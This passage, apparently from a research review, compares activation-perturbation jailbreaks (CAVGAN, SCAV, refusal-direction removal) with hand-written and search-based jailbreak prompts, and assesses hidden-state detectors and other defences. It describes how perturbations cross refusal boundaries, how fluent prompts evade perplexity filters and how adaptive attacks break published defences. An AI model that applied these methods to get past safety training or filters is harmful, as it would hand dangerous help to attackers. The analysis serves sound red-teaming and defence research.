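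SCAV's advantage over older calculated directions is smaller than the keyword results suggest. On Llama-2-7B-chat, GPT-4 judged that SCAV got answers to 96% of AdvBench requests and RepE to 90%, a difference of three requests. Both got answers to 98% of StrongREJECT requests. However, RepE's replies had many more language flaws.

In a side experiment, Xu and colleagues found that how well SCAV worked depended on how they trained the probe that defines its boundary. Probe training usually includes a penalty on large weights. When they penalized the squares of the weights, which tends to spread $w$ over many dimensions, SCAV's keyword success on Llama-2-7B-chat was 98% to 100%. When they penalized the absolute values, which concentrates $w$ in a few dimensions, it was 0% at every penalty strength they tried.

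The experiment suggests that only some of the surfaces that separate the training data are useful for changing the model's behavior. Xu and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the probes trained with the second penalty, so those probes may have been bad classifiers. If they were accurate, the experiment is strong evidence that a surface can fit the labels and still miss the refusal boundary. CAVGAN's discriminator could have the same problem.

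### When a generator could do better

If the refusal boundary is flat and the probe has found it, a generator cannot improve on SCAV's step. At best, it learns to reproduce SCAV's formula, and any error in the direction it chooses makes the necessary step longer.

A generator might outperform a probe that has found the wrong flat surface, but a better probe would too. The case for a generator therefore depends on the best direction varying between requests, as it would if the boundary were curved or the model had several refusal mechanisms.

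If a hidden-state space had two dimensions and the model refused everything inside a circle of radius 10 around the origin, a request at $(9, 0)$ could leave the circle with a step of 1 to the right, and one at $(-9, 0)$ with a step of 1 to the left. An attack that pushed every request to the right would need a step of 19 for the second one. A generator that gave each request its own direction would need much shorter steps, which would presumably do less damage to the text.

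CAVGAN's generator may not find them. Its loss rewards states that the discriminator classifies as harmless. If all the harmless training requests lie to the right of the circle, the discriminator has no harmless examples on the left, and its output there depends on how it extrapolates. The generator may well send both requests to the right. Even if Gao and colleagues are correct that jailbreaks leave the harmful region in many directions, CAVGAN's training does little to make the generator find them.

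Later work suggests that a high success rate doesn't require a separate direction for each request. In *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a model's weights once to remove a direction associated with refusal, then used the edited model for every request. They report an average success rate of 99.45% across four open models on HarmBench. In the main text, they define success as an unrestricted reply but don't name the judge there.

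The rate depended on the method used to find the direction. The standard method, which takes the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, gave 38.17%. Comparing harmful requests with jailbroken versions of the same requests, which kept the topic roughly constant, raised the rate to 48.50%. Using a sparse autoencoder instead, a network that breaks a hidden state into many separate features, raised it to 60.50%. The two changes together raised it to 99.45%. A good choice of training pairs may therefore help more than a flexible generator, though nobody has compared the two on the same models and requests.

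### How many examples each method needs

SCAV needs very little training data. Xu and colleagues trained it on five random sets of five pairs of harmful and harmless requests each, and keyword success on Llama-2-7B-chat averaged close to 100%. CAVGAN seemed to need about 80 training samples, though on a different model and perhaps with a different judge. A probe should need fewer samples than a GAN because it has far fewer weights to learn.

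So few pairs are enough because the hidden states of harmful requests lie far from those of harmless ones. In Xu and colleagues' training data for Llama-2-7B-chat, the median distance between a harmful and a harmless request was 114, versus 58 between two harmful requests and 84 between two harmless ones. Even a probe trained on a single pair classified 92% to 98% of test requests correctly at layer 15, but only 61% to 87% at layer 10.

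The five-pair result is from 2024, on a model that was already a year old. It was scored with the keyword judge and doesn't show how many replies were coherent. In the main comparison, which used 140 requests of each kind, SCAV's replies on the same model had few language flaws.

Li and colleagues state that they used the same training data as Xu and colleagues, but their sets contain 100 requests of each kind, not 140. They don't explain the difference. Both sets are far larger than SCAV seems to need, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would rank with scarce data.

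### Missing controls

In the most important missing experiment, Li and colleagues would train the discriminator once on the original hidden states, freeze it, and then train the same generator to fool it. If this attack worked as well as CAVGAN's, training the networks against each other would add nothing to the attack, though it might still help the defence. Results from earlier attacks are mixed. AdvGAN did almost as well in one test without its discriminator, but both AdvGAN and SEBA did better when their stand-ins for the target model were trained on perturbed inputs. Those stand-ins received feedback from the target, which CAVGAN's discriminator does not.

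A related test would replace the generator's output for each request with its average output over many requests. If the average worked as well, the generator would have used a lot of compute to learn a single direction.

Li and colleagues also don't compare their attack with removing the refusal direction, a simple method that Arditi and colleagues had published a year earlier. The result of such a comparison would depend on the set-up. When Zhou, Song and colleagues used this method as a baseline, its success rate was 17.12% on Llama-3.1-8B, 60.30% on Mistral-7B and 22.60% on Llama-2-7B. The Llama-2-7B figure matches Arditi and colleagues' result with the default system prompt but is far below their result without it, so a fair comparison with CAVGAN would have to use the same prompt format for both methods.

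The attack results also lack a baseline for the unperturbed models. Some chat models answer many undisguised harmful requests, as Zhou, Yu and colleagues found with one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. If the newer Mistral model is similarly permissive, part of CAVGAN's 94.29% is not due to the attack. Testing a random perturbation of the same length would also help show how many refusals any disturbance of that size prevents.

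Each CAVGAN result appears to come from a single training run. Zhou, Song and colleagues ran each attack three times with different random seeds, and most of the standard deviations were between 0.5 and 2 points. A GAN trained on a few hundred hidden states could easily vary more than that. The gap by which the generator trails SCAV on Qwen and Llama might disappear or double in a second run.

Li and colleagues have released their code, so other groups could run all of these controls, but no independent replication of CAVGAN appears to have been published. *Depth Charge* (2026), which attacks the attention heads in a model's deeper layers, cites the CAVGAN paper. The main comparison by Zhou, Song and colleagues omits CAVGAN, though it covers eleven other attacks, including three that act on the model's internal states or its tendency to refuse.

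## How generated attacks compare with hand-written jailbreak prompts

Li and colleagues compared CAVGAN's attack with SCAV and JRE, two methods that also change hidden states, but never with hand-written jailbreak prompts. Any comparison with those prompts is therefore indirect, because it has to rely on papers that used other models, requests and judges.

The CAVGAN paper's defence experiment includes one relevant result. Before adding a defence, Li and colleagues sent the three main target models harmful requests wrapped in jailbreak templates from SafeEdit, a public test set. The templates succeeded 74.88% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 88.66% on Llama-3.1-8B and 81.41% on Mistral-8B. The generator's "unsafe" rate on AdvBench was 9 points higher on Qwen, about the same on Llama and 13 points higher on Mistral. Small gaps aren't meaningful because the requests were different, the judge may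 have been different, and some of the templates may not be hand-written. But these models were evidently easy to jailbreak with text alone, which makes the generator's success on them less impressive.

### Access and cost

An attacker can use a hand-written prompt wherever a model accepts text, including a chat window, but needs white-box access to apply a generated perturbation. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* that white-box methods are often infeasible against models whose owners keep the weights private.

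Someone with white-box access can also fine-tune the model on harmful examples until its safety training no longer holds, or edit the weights once to remove the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. Either method produces an ordinary model that complies without further intervention, whereas CAVGAN's generator has to run alongside the model on every request. So I doubt CAVGAN lets them do much they couldn't already do. It is more useful to researchers, who can switch the perturbation on and off and compare the same model's replies.

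Once trained, the generator needs very little compute per request because it has only about 1% as many weights as the language model it attacks, but the attacker has to pay for a computer that can run the language model. With a hand-written prompt, the model's owner supplies the computer, and the attacker mainly needs time to write. If a template takes ten hours to write and works on a thousand requests, that is 36 seconds of writing per request.

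Automated searches for text usually need the most queries. GCG, a widely used method, uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens.

### Tests on Llama 2

The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They tested SCAV's perturbations, a hand-written prompt called DeepInception, and three methods that search for text automatically: GCG, AutoDAN and a text version of SCAV. They used 50 requests from AdvBench and 50 from StrongREJECT. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an answer GPT-4 judged useful, first for AdvBench and then for StrongREJECT.

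| Attack | What it changes | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | Text, hand-written | 10 / 8 | 4 / 12 |
| GCG | Text, found by search | 10 / 16 | 10 / 16 |
| AutoDAN | Text, found by search | 14 / 10 | 14 / 16 |
| SCAV, text version | Text, found by search | 44 / 40 | 28 / 46 |
| SCAV, perturbations | Hidden states | 92 / 96 | 96 / 98 |

With 50 requests, 10% is only five useful answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%. The interval for 92% runs from about 81% to 97%, so chance can't explain the gap between DeepInception and the perturbations.

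DeepInception's success rate on the 7B model was much higher by keyword matching, at 42% and 46%. It often suppressed the refusal without producing a useful answer. GPT-4 flagged language flaws, such as repetition or vague paragraphs, in 60% and 76% of the replies to DeepInception, compared with 2% and 10% of the replies under SCAV's perturbations. This may be surprising, since perturbations are known for garbling text.

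Xu and colleagues also tested AIM, another hand-written template, on the version of Llama-2-7B-chat trained to unlearn harmful knowledge. AIM succeeded on 0.5% of AdvBench requests, judged by keyword matching, and the model's replies had an average harmfulness score of 1.03 out of 5. SCAV's perturbations reached 97.34% and 4.72. The automated text attacks AutoDAN and GCG did little better than AIM, succeeding on 2.88% and 8.26% of requests.

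These figures don't show how much the unlearning contributed to AIM's failure, because Xu and colleagues give no result for AIM on the original model. Llama 2 was already unusually resistant to attacks in text. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) later reported that AutoDAN succeeded on 94.3% of requests with Mistral-7B and on none with Llama-2-7B, as judged by the HarmBench classifier. The advantage of perturbations over text is probably largest on models like Llama 2. Perturbations had much less room to improve on templates in the newer models that CAVGAN attacked, where templates succeeded at least three quarters of the time.

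### Fixed templates and people who adapt

DeepInception and AIM are fixed jailbreak templates, which developers can train a model to refuse once they are public. But a skilled person can change the prompt after reading a refusal and try again.

Trying more prompts raises the chance of success, even for someone who learns nothing from each refusal. Suppose a person has 20 prompts that each work on 10% of requests, and that their successes are independent. At least one prompt then works on $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, of requests. The true figure would be lower, because real prompts often fail on the same requests. But someone who learns from each refusal should do better than someone working through a list.

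In one experiment, Xu and colleagues attacked GPT-4 with prompts from several methods and kept the best result for each request. SCAV's text prompts drew useful answers to 36% of the StrongREJECT requests. Adding prompts from AutoDAN and DeepInception raised this to 54%, or nine more requests out of 50. On Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN had succeeded on only 10% of the same test set and DeepInception on 8%.

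Nasr and colleagues studied how much stronger a defence can look when it is tested only with fixed attacks. They designed attacks for each of 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Against one model trained to ignore instructions planted in the documents it reads, a standard set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search 96%.

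More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69% and the fixed attacks broke none. This is good evidence that people find weaknesses that programs miss, but 100% isn't a typical person's success rate, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it.

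Nasr and colleagues' results from human attackers also concern prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes for someone else. A model can follow such instructions without crossing its refusal boundary, because the hidden task may not be one it was trained to refuse. The paper's main results on jailbreak defences come from automated attacks, which reached success rates of 96% to 100% on HarmBench.

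The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, provides better evidence about how people get past refusals. Its staff look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges that a harmful project would need. This standard is more demanding than that of the CAVGAN and SCAV tests, which count single bad replies to single requests.

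AISI's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, but the expert time needed was rising, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Finding a jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. AISI says the increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request. Its testers later found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

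In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the cheaper targets, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. That figure is a lower limit on the cost, so such a jailbreak may still exist.

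In these tests, a commercial system may combine the model's own refusals with separate filters on requests and replies, and a successful prompt has to get past all of them. CAVGAN was tested on bare models, without such filters, that the researchers ran themselves. A 90% success rate on a bare 8-billion-parameter model therefore can't be compared directly with a jailbreak that takes experts many hours to find, and finding that jailbreak may well be the greater achievement.

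### Transfer to other models

A perturbation is specific to the model it was made for. The same coordinate of a hidden state can stand for different things in two models, and if their hidden states have different lengths, the vector can't be added at all. Xu and colleagues nevertheless applied SCAV perturbations made for some open models to others and found that keyword success was sometimes quite high. They could not say when this works or why. Li and colleagues report no such test for CAVGAN.

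I don't think it matters much in practice that perturbations transfer between models. An attacker would need white-box access to the second model, and could then train a new perturbation on it from a few examples. The result is more interesting as a hint that some models represent harmful requests in similar ways.

An attacker can develop a text prompt on an open model and use it on a closed one. Xu and colleagues did this with an April 2024 version of GPT-4.

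| Source of the prompts | SCAV, text version | AutoDAN | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 / 20 | 26 / 18 | 2 / 16 |
| Llama-2-13B | 60 / 22 | 24 / 16 | 0 / 10 |

The figures are again the percentages of AdvBench and StrongREJECT requests that drew a useful answer, as judged by GPT-4. SCAV's text prompts were far ahead on AdvBench, but on StrongREJECT they beat AutoDAN by only one request in the first row and three in the second. On AdvBench they worked better on GPT-4 than on the Llama models they came from, where the rates were 44% and 28%. GPT-4 may have been less resistant to this kind of text than Llama 2 was.

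This is the only way knowledge of hidden states could threaten a model whose weights are private. But the evidence for it is from 2024, and AISI's results suggest that the best-defended models have since become much harder to attack.

### Putting a perturbation into words

SCAV's text version also gives an estimate of how much less effective an attack is when it has to use text. On Llama-2-7B, the perturbations drew useful answers to 92% and 96% of requests, and the text prompts to 44% and 40%. On the 13B model, the rates were 96% and 98% for the perturbations and 28% and 46% for the text prompts.

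Converting a perturbation into a prompt unavoidably loses some of the attack's effectiveness, because a perturbation can produce hidden states that no prompt can. The prompt also has to preserve the original request, which rules out most of the wordings that the model would classify as harmless.

The search is harder as well. Xu and colleagues looked for added text $S$ that makes this product small:

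$$P(h_S)\,\|h_S - h\|$$

Here $h$ is the last-layer hidden state of the original request, $h_S$ is the state after adding the text, and $P$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the request is harmful. The second factor is meant to keep the replies coherent. But the product is also small when the text barely changes the hidden state, even if $P$ is still close to one, so a low value doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Unlike the best perturbation, the best text isn't given by a formula, so it has to be found by trial and error.

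Using hidden states still made the search much more effective. SCAV's text version uses AutoDAN's search procedure but optimizes the prompt against the probe instead of making a particular opening to the reply more likely. On Llama-2-7B, this change raised the share of useful answers from 14% to 44% on AdvBench and from 10% to 40% on StrongREJECT.

*LatentBreak* keeps the request short and replaces individual words with near-synonyms. It accepts a replacement only if the target model's hidden state moves closer to the average for harmless requests and a second language model classifies the intent as unchanged. The attacker needs to read the target's hidden states but doesn't need to alter them. The search can try several thousand wordings of a single 12-word request.

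Mura and colleagues tested the attack on 159 HarmBench requests and used the HarmBench classifier to judge the results. They compared it with several other attacks, including SAA, which combines a long fixed template with a string found by search.

| Model | No attack | LatentBreak | SAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 10.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 28.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 54.7% | 94.3% |
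| Mistral-7B | 17.0% | 75.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% |

Small wording changes jailbroke some models most of the time but did little against Llama 2, which SCAV's perturbations had defeated almost completely. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the size of the gap is uncertain. SAA did better than LatentBreak on eight of the 13 models tested. LatentBreak did better on Qwen-7B, GPT-OSS-20B and three models specially trained to resist jailbreaks.

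Mura and colleagues tested whether the hidden states were responsible for LatentBreak's success by guiding the same word-replacement procedure with the probability of an affirmative reply instead. On 50 AdvBench requests, the average success rate across seven models was 49% with hidden states and 17% with reply probability. The unchanged requests succeeded 9% of the time.

Distance to the average harmless state is nevertheless a crude guide. If the refusal boundary is flat and $\hat w$ is a vector of length one perpendicular to it, the squared distance from a hidden state $h$ to the harmless average $\mu$ splits into two parts:

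$$\|h - \mu\|^2 = \left(\hat w^\top (h - \mu)\right)^2 + \|h_\parallel - \mu_\parallel\|^2$$

The vectors $h_\parallel$ and $\mu_\parallel$ are the parts of $h$ and $\mu$ parallel to the boundary. Only the first term relates to crossing the boundary. Suppose a state is 3 units from the average in the perpendicular direction and 10 units in the parallel directions, for a total distance of 10.4. If a new word reduces the parallel distance from 10 to 8, the total distance falls to 8.5, and the search would accept the word even though the state is no closer to the boundary.

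The best layer also differs between the two kinds of attack. CAVGAN's perturbations worked best near the middle of the model, while Mura and colleagues chose the last layer for seven of their 13 models. This makes sense if they only measure the last layer rather than perturb it. A perturbation there can do little except change the next token's scores, but a new wording that makes the last layer's state look harmless has usually changed the earlier layers too.

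Text attacks can succeed even against a defence that *LatentBreak* struggled with. Circuit Breakers, one of the defences in the *LatentBreak* tests, trains a model to break off its reply when its hidden states indicate harmful content. LatentBreak succeeded on 5.7% of requests to one model protected this way and 23.9% of requests to another. Nasr and colleagues reached 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, using a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks. Their set-up was different, but the contrast suggests that much of LatentBreak's weakness comes from its restriction to near-synonyms rather than from its use of text.

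### Readability and filters

Many automated text attacks produce strings that no person would write. A filter can catch these by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. Mura and colleagues built a filter that checks the ten-token stretch of a prompt with the highest perplexity, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts. On Qwen2.5-7B, the filter cut SAA's success rate from 94.3% to 2.5% and GCG's from 40.3% to zero, but LatentBreak's fell only from 54.7% to 54.1%.

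The paper did not test hand-written prompts against this filter. It notes that an earlier detector based on perplexity caught strings found by automated search but was ineffective against jailbreaks written by people. This is to be expected, since people write fluent text.

A perturbation adds no text, so a perplexity filter has nothing unusual to find. But the harmful request remains in plain words, so a separate model that screens requests by topic could easily recognize it, whereas a hand-written prompt may disguise its purpose well enough to get past both the screening model and the target. The screening model rarely helps the defender against perturbations, though, because an attacker who runs the target can leave it out.

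### Variety and what a success reveals

CAVGAN's perturbations may all point in nearly the same direction, but hand-written prompts vary widely. Pan and colleagues gathered 100 templates from public sources and their own writing, and sorted them into three families. One family changes the form of the text, another redirects the model's task or viewpoint, and the third sets up an identity or a situation for the model. Such varied templates may well cross the refusal boundary in different places, which would make them a harder test for a detector than one generator's output.

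People can also read a successful prompt for clues about why it worked. Pan and colleagues combined their templates with 50 harmful requests and tried the resulting 5,000 prompts on seven models, making 35,000 attempts. They labelled the prompts with 37 readable features, such as length and tone, and used a language model to sort the replies. From this they inferred which features directly cause harmful answers, including one about the persona and one about the number of steps in the task.

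This evidence is weaker than the number of attempts makes it look. Most of the features describe the template, so each template has nearly the same features in all 350 of its attempts. The effective sample for separating the effects of 37 features is therefore closer to 100 templates than to 35,000 attempts, and the effects of features that tend to occur in the same templates will be very hard to separate. However, Pan and colleagues did find that adding the features they had identified raised attack success rates, which is a better test of cause and effect than the original data.

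A perturbation allows a cleaner experiment than a hand-written prompt, because a researcher can change its direction, length or layer while keeping every word of the request the same. If the model stops refusing, the perturbation caused the change. But the experiment reveals less than a successful hand-written prompt, which is evidence both that the model has harmful knowledge and that someone can obtain it by typing. The answers from the unlearned Llama 2 model showed only that the knowledge was still there.

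## Using the discriminator as a defence

An attacker with white-box access can delete a detector, so a detector that reads hidden states mainly helps an owner who runs a model for other people and lets them send only text. The threat in that setting is jailbreak prompts. CAVGAN's discriminator is trained on plain harmful requests and the generator's perturbed states, but no jailbreak prompts, so its value as a defence depends on whether it generalises to them.

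### Detection followed by a warning

When a request $Q$ arrives, the language model $M$ computes its hidden state $h_Q$ at the chosen layer, and the discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that the request is harmful. If this probability is below a threshold $p_0$, the model answers as usual. Otherwise, it answers again with a warning $P_{\text{safe}}$ in front of the request:

$$\text{reply} = \begin{cases} M(Q) & \text{if } D(h_Q) < p_0 \\ M(P_{\text{safe}} \oplus Q) & \text{if } D(h_Q) \ge p_0 \end{cases}$$

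The symbol $\oplus$ means joining two texts. The warning tells the model that the input contains disguised harmful content and instructs it to refuse, starting with a stock apology. The discriminator therefore never blocks a request itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that generating a second reply takes time. In principle, the discriminator's output is available before the first reply begins, so the model would only have to process the prompt twice.

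### Results on jailbreak templates and harmless requests

Li and colleagues tested the defence on jailbreak templates from SafeEdit and harmless requests from the Alpaca instruction dataset. They compared it with SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, which make random changes to a prompt to detect or disrupt an attack. In each cell below, the first figure is the defence success rate (100% minus the attack success rate), and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that the model still answered.

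| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | RA-LLM | CAVGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.12 / 98.00 | 54.22 / 75.77 | 78.60 / 85.80 | 91.12 / 91.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.34 / 99.60 | 48.97 / 81.03 | 73.78 / 92.80 | 77.22 / 93.60 |
| Mistral-8B | 18.59 / 99.60 | 52.07 / 81.85 | 71.18 / 89.20 | 76.37 / 91.06 |

CAVGAN beat SmoothLLM and RA-LLM on both measures for every model. Its defence success rate was higher than RA-LLM's by 12.5 percentage points on Qwen, 5.2 on Mistral and 3.4 on Llama. SmoothLLM may be a weak baseline here, because changing a few characters should not alter the meaning of a template written in ordinary language.

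The paper's abstract gives an average defence success rate of 84.17%. This is the mean for Qwen and Llama only, and including Mistral lowers it to 81.57%. The accompanying text also discusses only two models.

Li and colleagues don't say how they judged replies in this experiment. Their warning is meant to make the model start its reply with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and both phrases are on the list of refusal keywords from their attack tests. If they used the same list here, a reply that apologized and then gave harmful instructions would count as a successful defence.

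Harmless requests usually far outnumber jailbreaks, so losing even a small percentage of harmless answers means losing many of them. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are jailbreaks like those in SafeEdit. On Qwen, the defence would stop six or seven more of them than the undefended model does, but about 660 harmless answers would be lost. That is roughly a hundred lost answers for each extra jailbreak stopped. An owner might accept this to prevent the model from helping with weapons, but probably not to prevent it from telling rude jokes.

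### What the warning contributes

A jailbreak that would have worked fails only if the discriminator flags it and the model then obeys the warning. Let $d$ be the share of such jailbreaks that the discriminator flags, and $w$ the share of flagged ones that the warning turns into refusals. If the attack success rate is $A_0$ without the defence and $A_1$ with it, then

$$A_1 = A_0(1 - dw), \qquad \text{so} \qquad dw = 1 - \frac{A_1}{A_0}$$

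provided that the warning never turns a refusal into an answer. On Qwen, $A_0$ is 74.88% and $A_1$ is 8.88%, so $dw$ is 0.88. It is 0.74 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral.

The paper gives only the product of two rates: how often the discriminator flagged these jailbreaks and how often the warning then worked. Neither rate can exceed one, so the discriminator must have flagged at least 88% of the jailbreaks on Qwen, 74% on Llama and 71% on Mistral, but it may have flagged more. On Llama, it could have flagged three quarters of them with a warning that almost always worked, or almost all of them with a warning that failed a quarter of the time. The defence would need a better detector in the first case and a better warning in the second.

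The defence also removed 6.7% of Qwen's answers to harmless requests (the paper prints 10.06%, which doesn't match its own figures), 6.0% of Llama's and 8.6% of Mistral's. The discriminator must have wrongly flagged at least that many requests, and more if the models sometimes answered despite the warning.

The warning produces all the additional refusals, and the discriminator keeps it from being added to harmless requests. Li and colleagues could have measured how much the discriminator helps by putting the warning before every request, but they do not report doing so.

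Results for a milder warning called Self-Reminder give some idea of what a warning can do on its own. Self-Reminder is an instruction to be responsible, and it doesn't claim that the request is harmful. In *HSF*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) applied it to every request as a baseline for their own detector. They measured attack success with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the reminder cut the success rate of DeepInception, the hand-written prompt, from 44% to zero. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, it cut DeepInception's rate from 67% to 19%, but AutoDAN's only from 98% to 92%. CAVGAN's warning is much more forceful and may do better, but even a perfect detector would achieve little if the warning didn't change the model's response.

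### The missing control

Li and colleagues attribute the defence's success to adversarial training, but they don't report training the discriminator without the generator. Trained alone, the discriminator would be an ordinary four-layer probe. Probes already separate harmful from harmless requests well, and if a jailbreak template leaves enough of the original request's hidden state intact, an ordinary probe might flag just as many jailbreaks.

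A fair comparison between the discriminator and a plain probe would have to hold the false alarm rate constant. Training on perturbed states moves the discriminator's boundary toward the harmless requests, so the discriminator should flag more jailbreaks but also more harmless requests. Lowering a plain probe's threshold has the same effect.

In the earlier example on a line, harmful requests were at $-2$, harmless ones at $2$ and disguised ones at $1$. The discriminator trained without disguised requests gave them a 0.02 probability of being harmful, and it would give the harmless requests 0.0003. With $p_0 = 0.01$, it would flag every disguised request and no harmless one, so the generator would be unnecessary.

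In thousands of dimensions, adversarial training can also change the direction and shape of the boundary, which lowering the threshold can't do. This might help the discriminator detect jailbreaks, or it might only fit it to one generator's outputs. It could even make detection worse, since a generator that disguised harmful states perfectly would leave the discriminator unable to tell them from harmless ones. The results so far don't distinguish between these possibilities.

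### Detectors trained without a GAN

Qian and colleagues built an ordinary classifier called Hidden State Filter. It joins the last layer's hidden states for the final few tokens of a prompt into one vector, and a small neural network uses this vector to calculate the probability that the prompt is harmful. The system blocks the request if the probability is above 0.5, without adding a warning that would complicate the results. They trained the network on 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless requests, 60 times as many as CAVGAN used. For Mistral, they also added requests wrapped in jailbreak templates.

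Six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 79% of the time on average against an undefended Mistral-7B-Instruct, as judged by Llama Guard 3, and 2% of the time with the filter. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the average fell from 24% to less than 1%. These tests used different models and attacks from CAVGAN's, so the results can't be used to rank the two methods, but they show that a hidden-state detector can sharply reduce jailbreak success without a generator.

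The filter is more fragile than it appears from these averages. Qian and colleagues also varied how many final tokens it reads. The table gives some of their results on Llama-2-7B-chat, including those for ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and nests it in a scenario. They measured the AUROC separately from the attacks.

| Final tokens read | AUROC | DeepInception success | ReNeLLM success |
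|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9999 | 48% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.9994 | 50% | 21% |
| 3 | 0.9994 | 12% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.9998 | 3% | 21% |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 58% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.9997 | 60% | 29% |
| 7 | 0.9999 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 66% | 31% |

Without the filter, DeepInception succeeded 44% of the time and ReNeLLM 20%. Blocking requests can't make an attack more successful, so the higher figures in the table must come from variation between runs or in the judge's ratings. In most settings, the filter apparently did nothing against these two attacks. The main results for this model use seven tokens, the only setting that stopped both. Qian and colleagues don't mention using a separate set of attacks to choose it.

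The AUROC is nearly perfect in every row, so it does not reveal these failures. A classifier can separate ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones almost without error and still give a nearly arbitrary output on an unfamiliar jailbreak. CAVGAN's discriminator, which has far fewer training examples, could vary as much between training runs.

A detector can also wait for the reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, found that at the end of the prompt, the hidden states of jailbreaks often overlap with those of harmless requests, but that they drift toward the harmful region as the model writes a harmful answer. Their system follows this drift at eight layers. At each one, it calculates

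$$r = d_{\text{harmless}} - d_{\text{harmful}}$$

where the two terms are the current hidden state's distances from the average harmless and average harmful states, adjusted for how widely each group spreads. The system smooths $r$ over recent tokens and averages it across layers. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the system pauses and asks a language model, by default the same one, whether the text so far is harmful. It then either stops the reply or resets the score and continues.

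The discriminator reduced the average success rate of 12 attacks, as judged by GPT-4o, from 52% to 2% on Llama-2-7B, from 57% to 4% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 75% to 10% on Mistral-7B and from 75% to 5% on Vicuna-7B. Qwen3Guard, a separate model that screened only the prompt text, reduced it to 7–9% on all four. Reading hidden states therefore gave at most a modest advantage in stopping attacks.

On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, Qwen3Guard raised Vicuna's false-positive rate by 12.4 points and TrajGuard raised it by 1.5. Neither produced any false positives on Alpaca. CAVGAN reduced the share of harmless Alpaca requests that were answered by at least six points, and the drop would probably be larger on requests like those in XSTest. Goal Prioritization, another baseline, guides the model through its prompt and uses no detector. It wrongly refused 13% of Alpaca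 requests, which suggests that CAVGAN's warning might cause a similar rate of wrong refusals if it were added to every request.

Much of TrajGuard's precision comes from the language model that checks its alarms. When Liu and colleagues removed this check, false positives on harmless requests rose by 18.4 points instead of 1.0. When they removed the hidden-state monitor and ran the check every 40 tokens, false positives stayed just as low, but the average delay per reply grew from 190 to 750 milliseconds. So the monitor mainly saves time by showing when a check is worthwhile. Liu and colleagues give no attack success rates for these two variants. The full system usually raised the alarm after about 18 to 33 tokens, but it took an average of 86 for DeepInception attacks, enough for several sentences of a harmful answer.

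### A generator that restores refusals

CAVGAN's defence discards the generator. ARREST, from Dasgupta and colleagues, instead uses the generator as the defence and the discriminator only to train it, which avoids the conflict between a perfect attack and a useful detector. ARREST shifts a base model's hidden states toward those of the safety-trained chat version of the same model. Dasgupta and colleagues also use the method to reduce factual errors.

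They first train a probe at each layer to tell the two models' hidden states apart, and choose the layer where it is most accurate. They then run each harmful request through both models, which gives a pair of states: $h$ from the base model and $\hat h$ from the chat model. The generator takes $h$ and outputs a complete replacement, $G(h)$, instead of a perturbation to add. The discriminator's output is the probability that a state came from the chat model. Training lowers the generator's loss:

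$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D(G(h)))] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\|G(h) - \hat h\|^2\right]$$

The first term is low when the new state passes for one of the chat model's states. The second, the reconstruction loss, is low when the new state is close to the chat model's state for the same request. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. CAVGAN has no reconstruction loss because it doesn't assign each harmful request a target state. ARREST's targets also come from a model trained to refuse, which links its training to refusal in a way that CAVGAN's is not.

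A second version adds a contrastive loss. To obtain two reference states, Dasgupta and colleagues follow a request with a refusal, which gives $\hat h^+$, and with the opening of a compliant answer, which gives $\hat h^-$. The loss applies until $G(h)$ is closer to $\hat h^+$ than to $\hat h^-$ by a set margin. With squared distances, its gradient with respect to the generator's output is

$$2(G(h) - \hat h^+) - 2(G(h) - \hat h^-) = 2(\hat h^- - \hat h^+)$$

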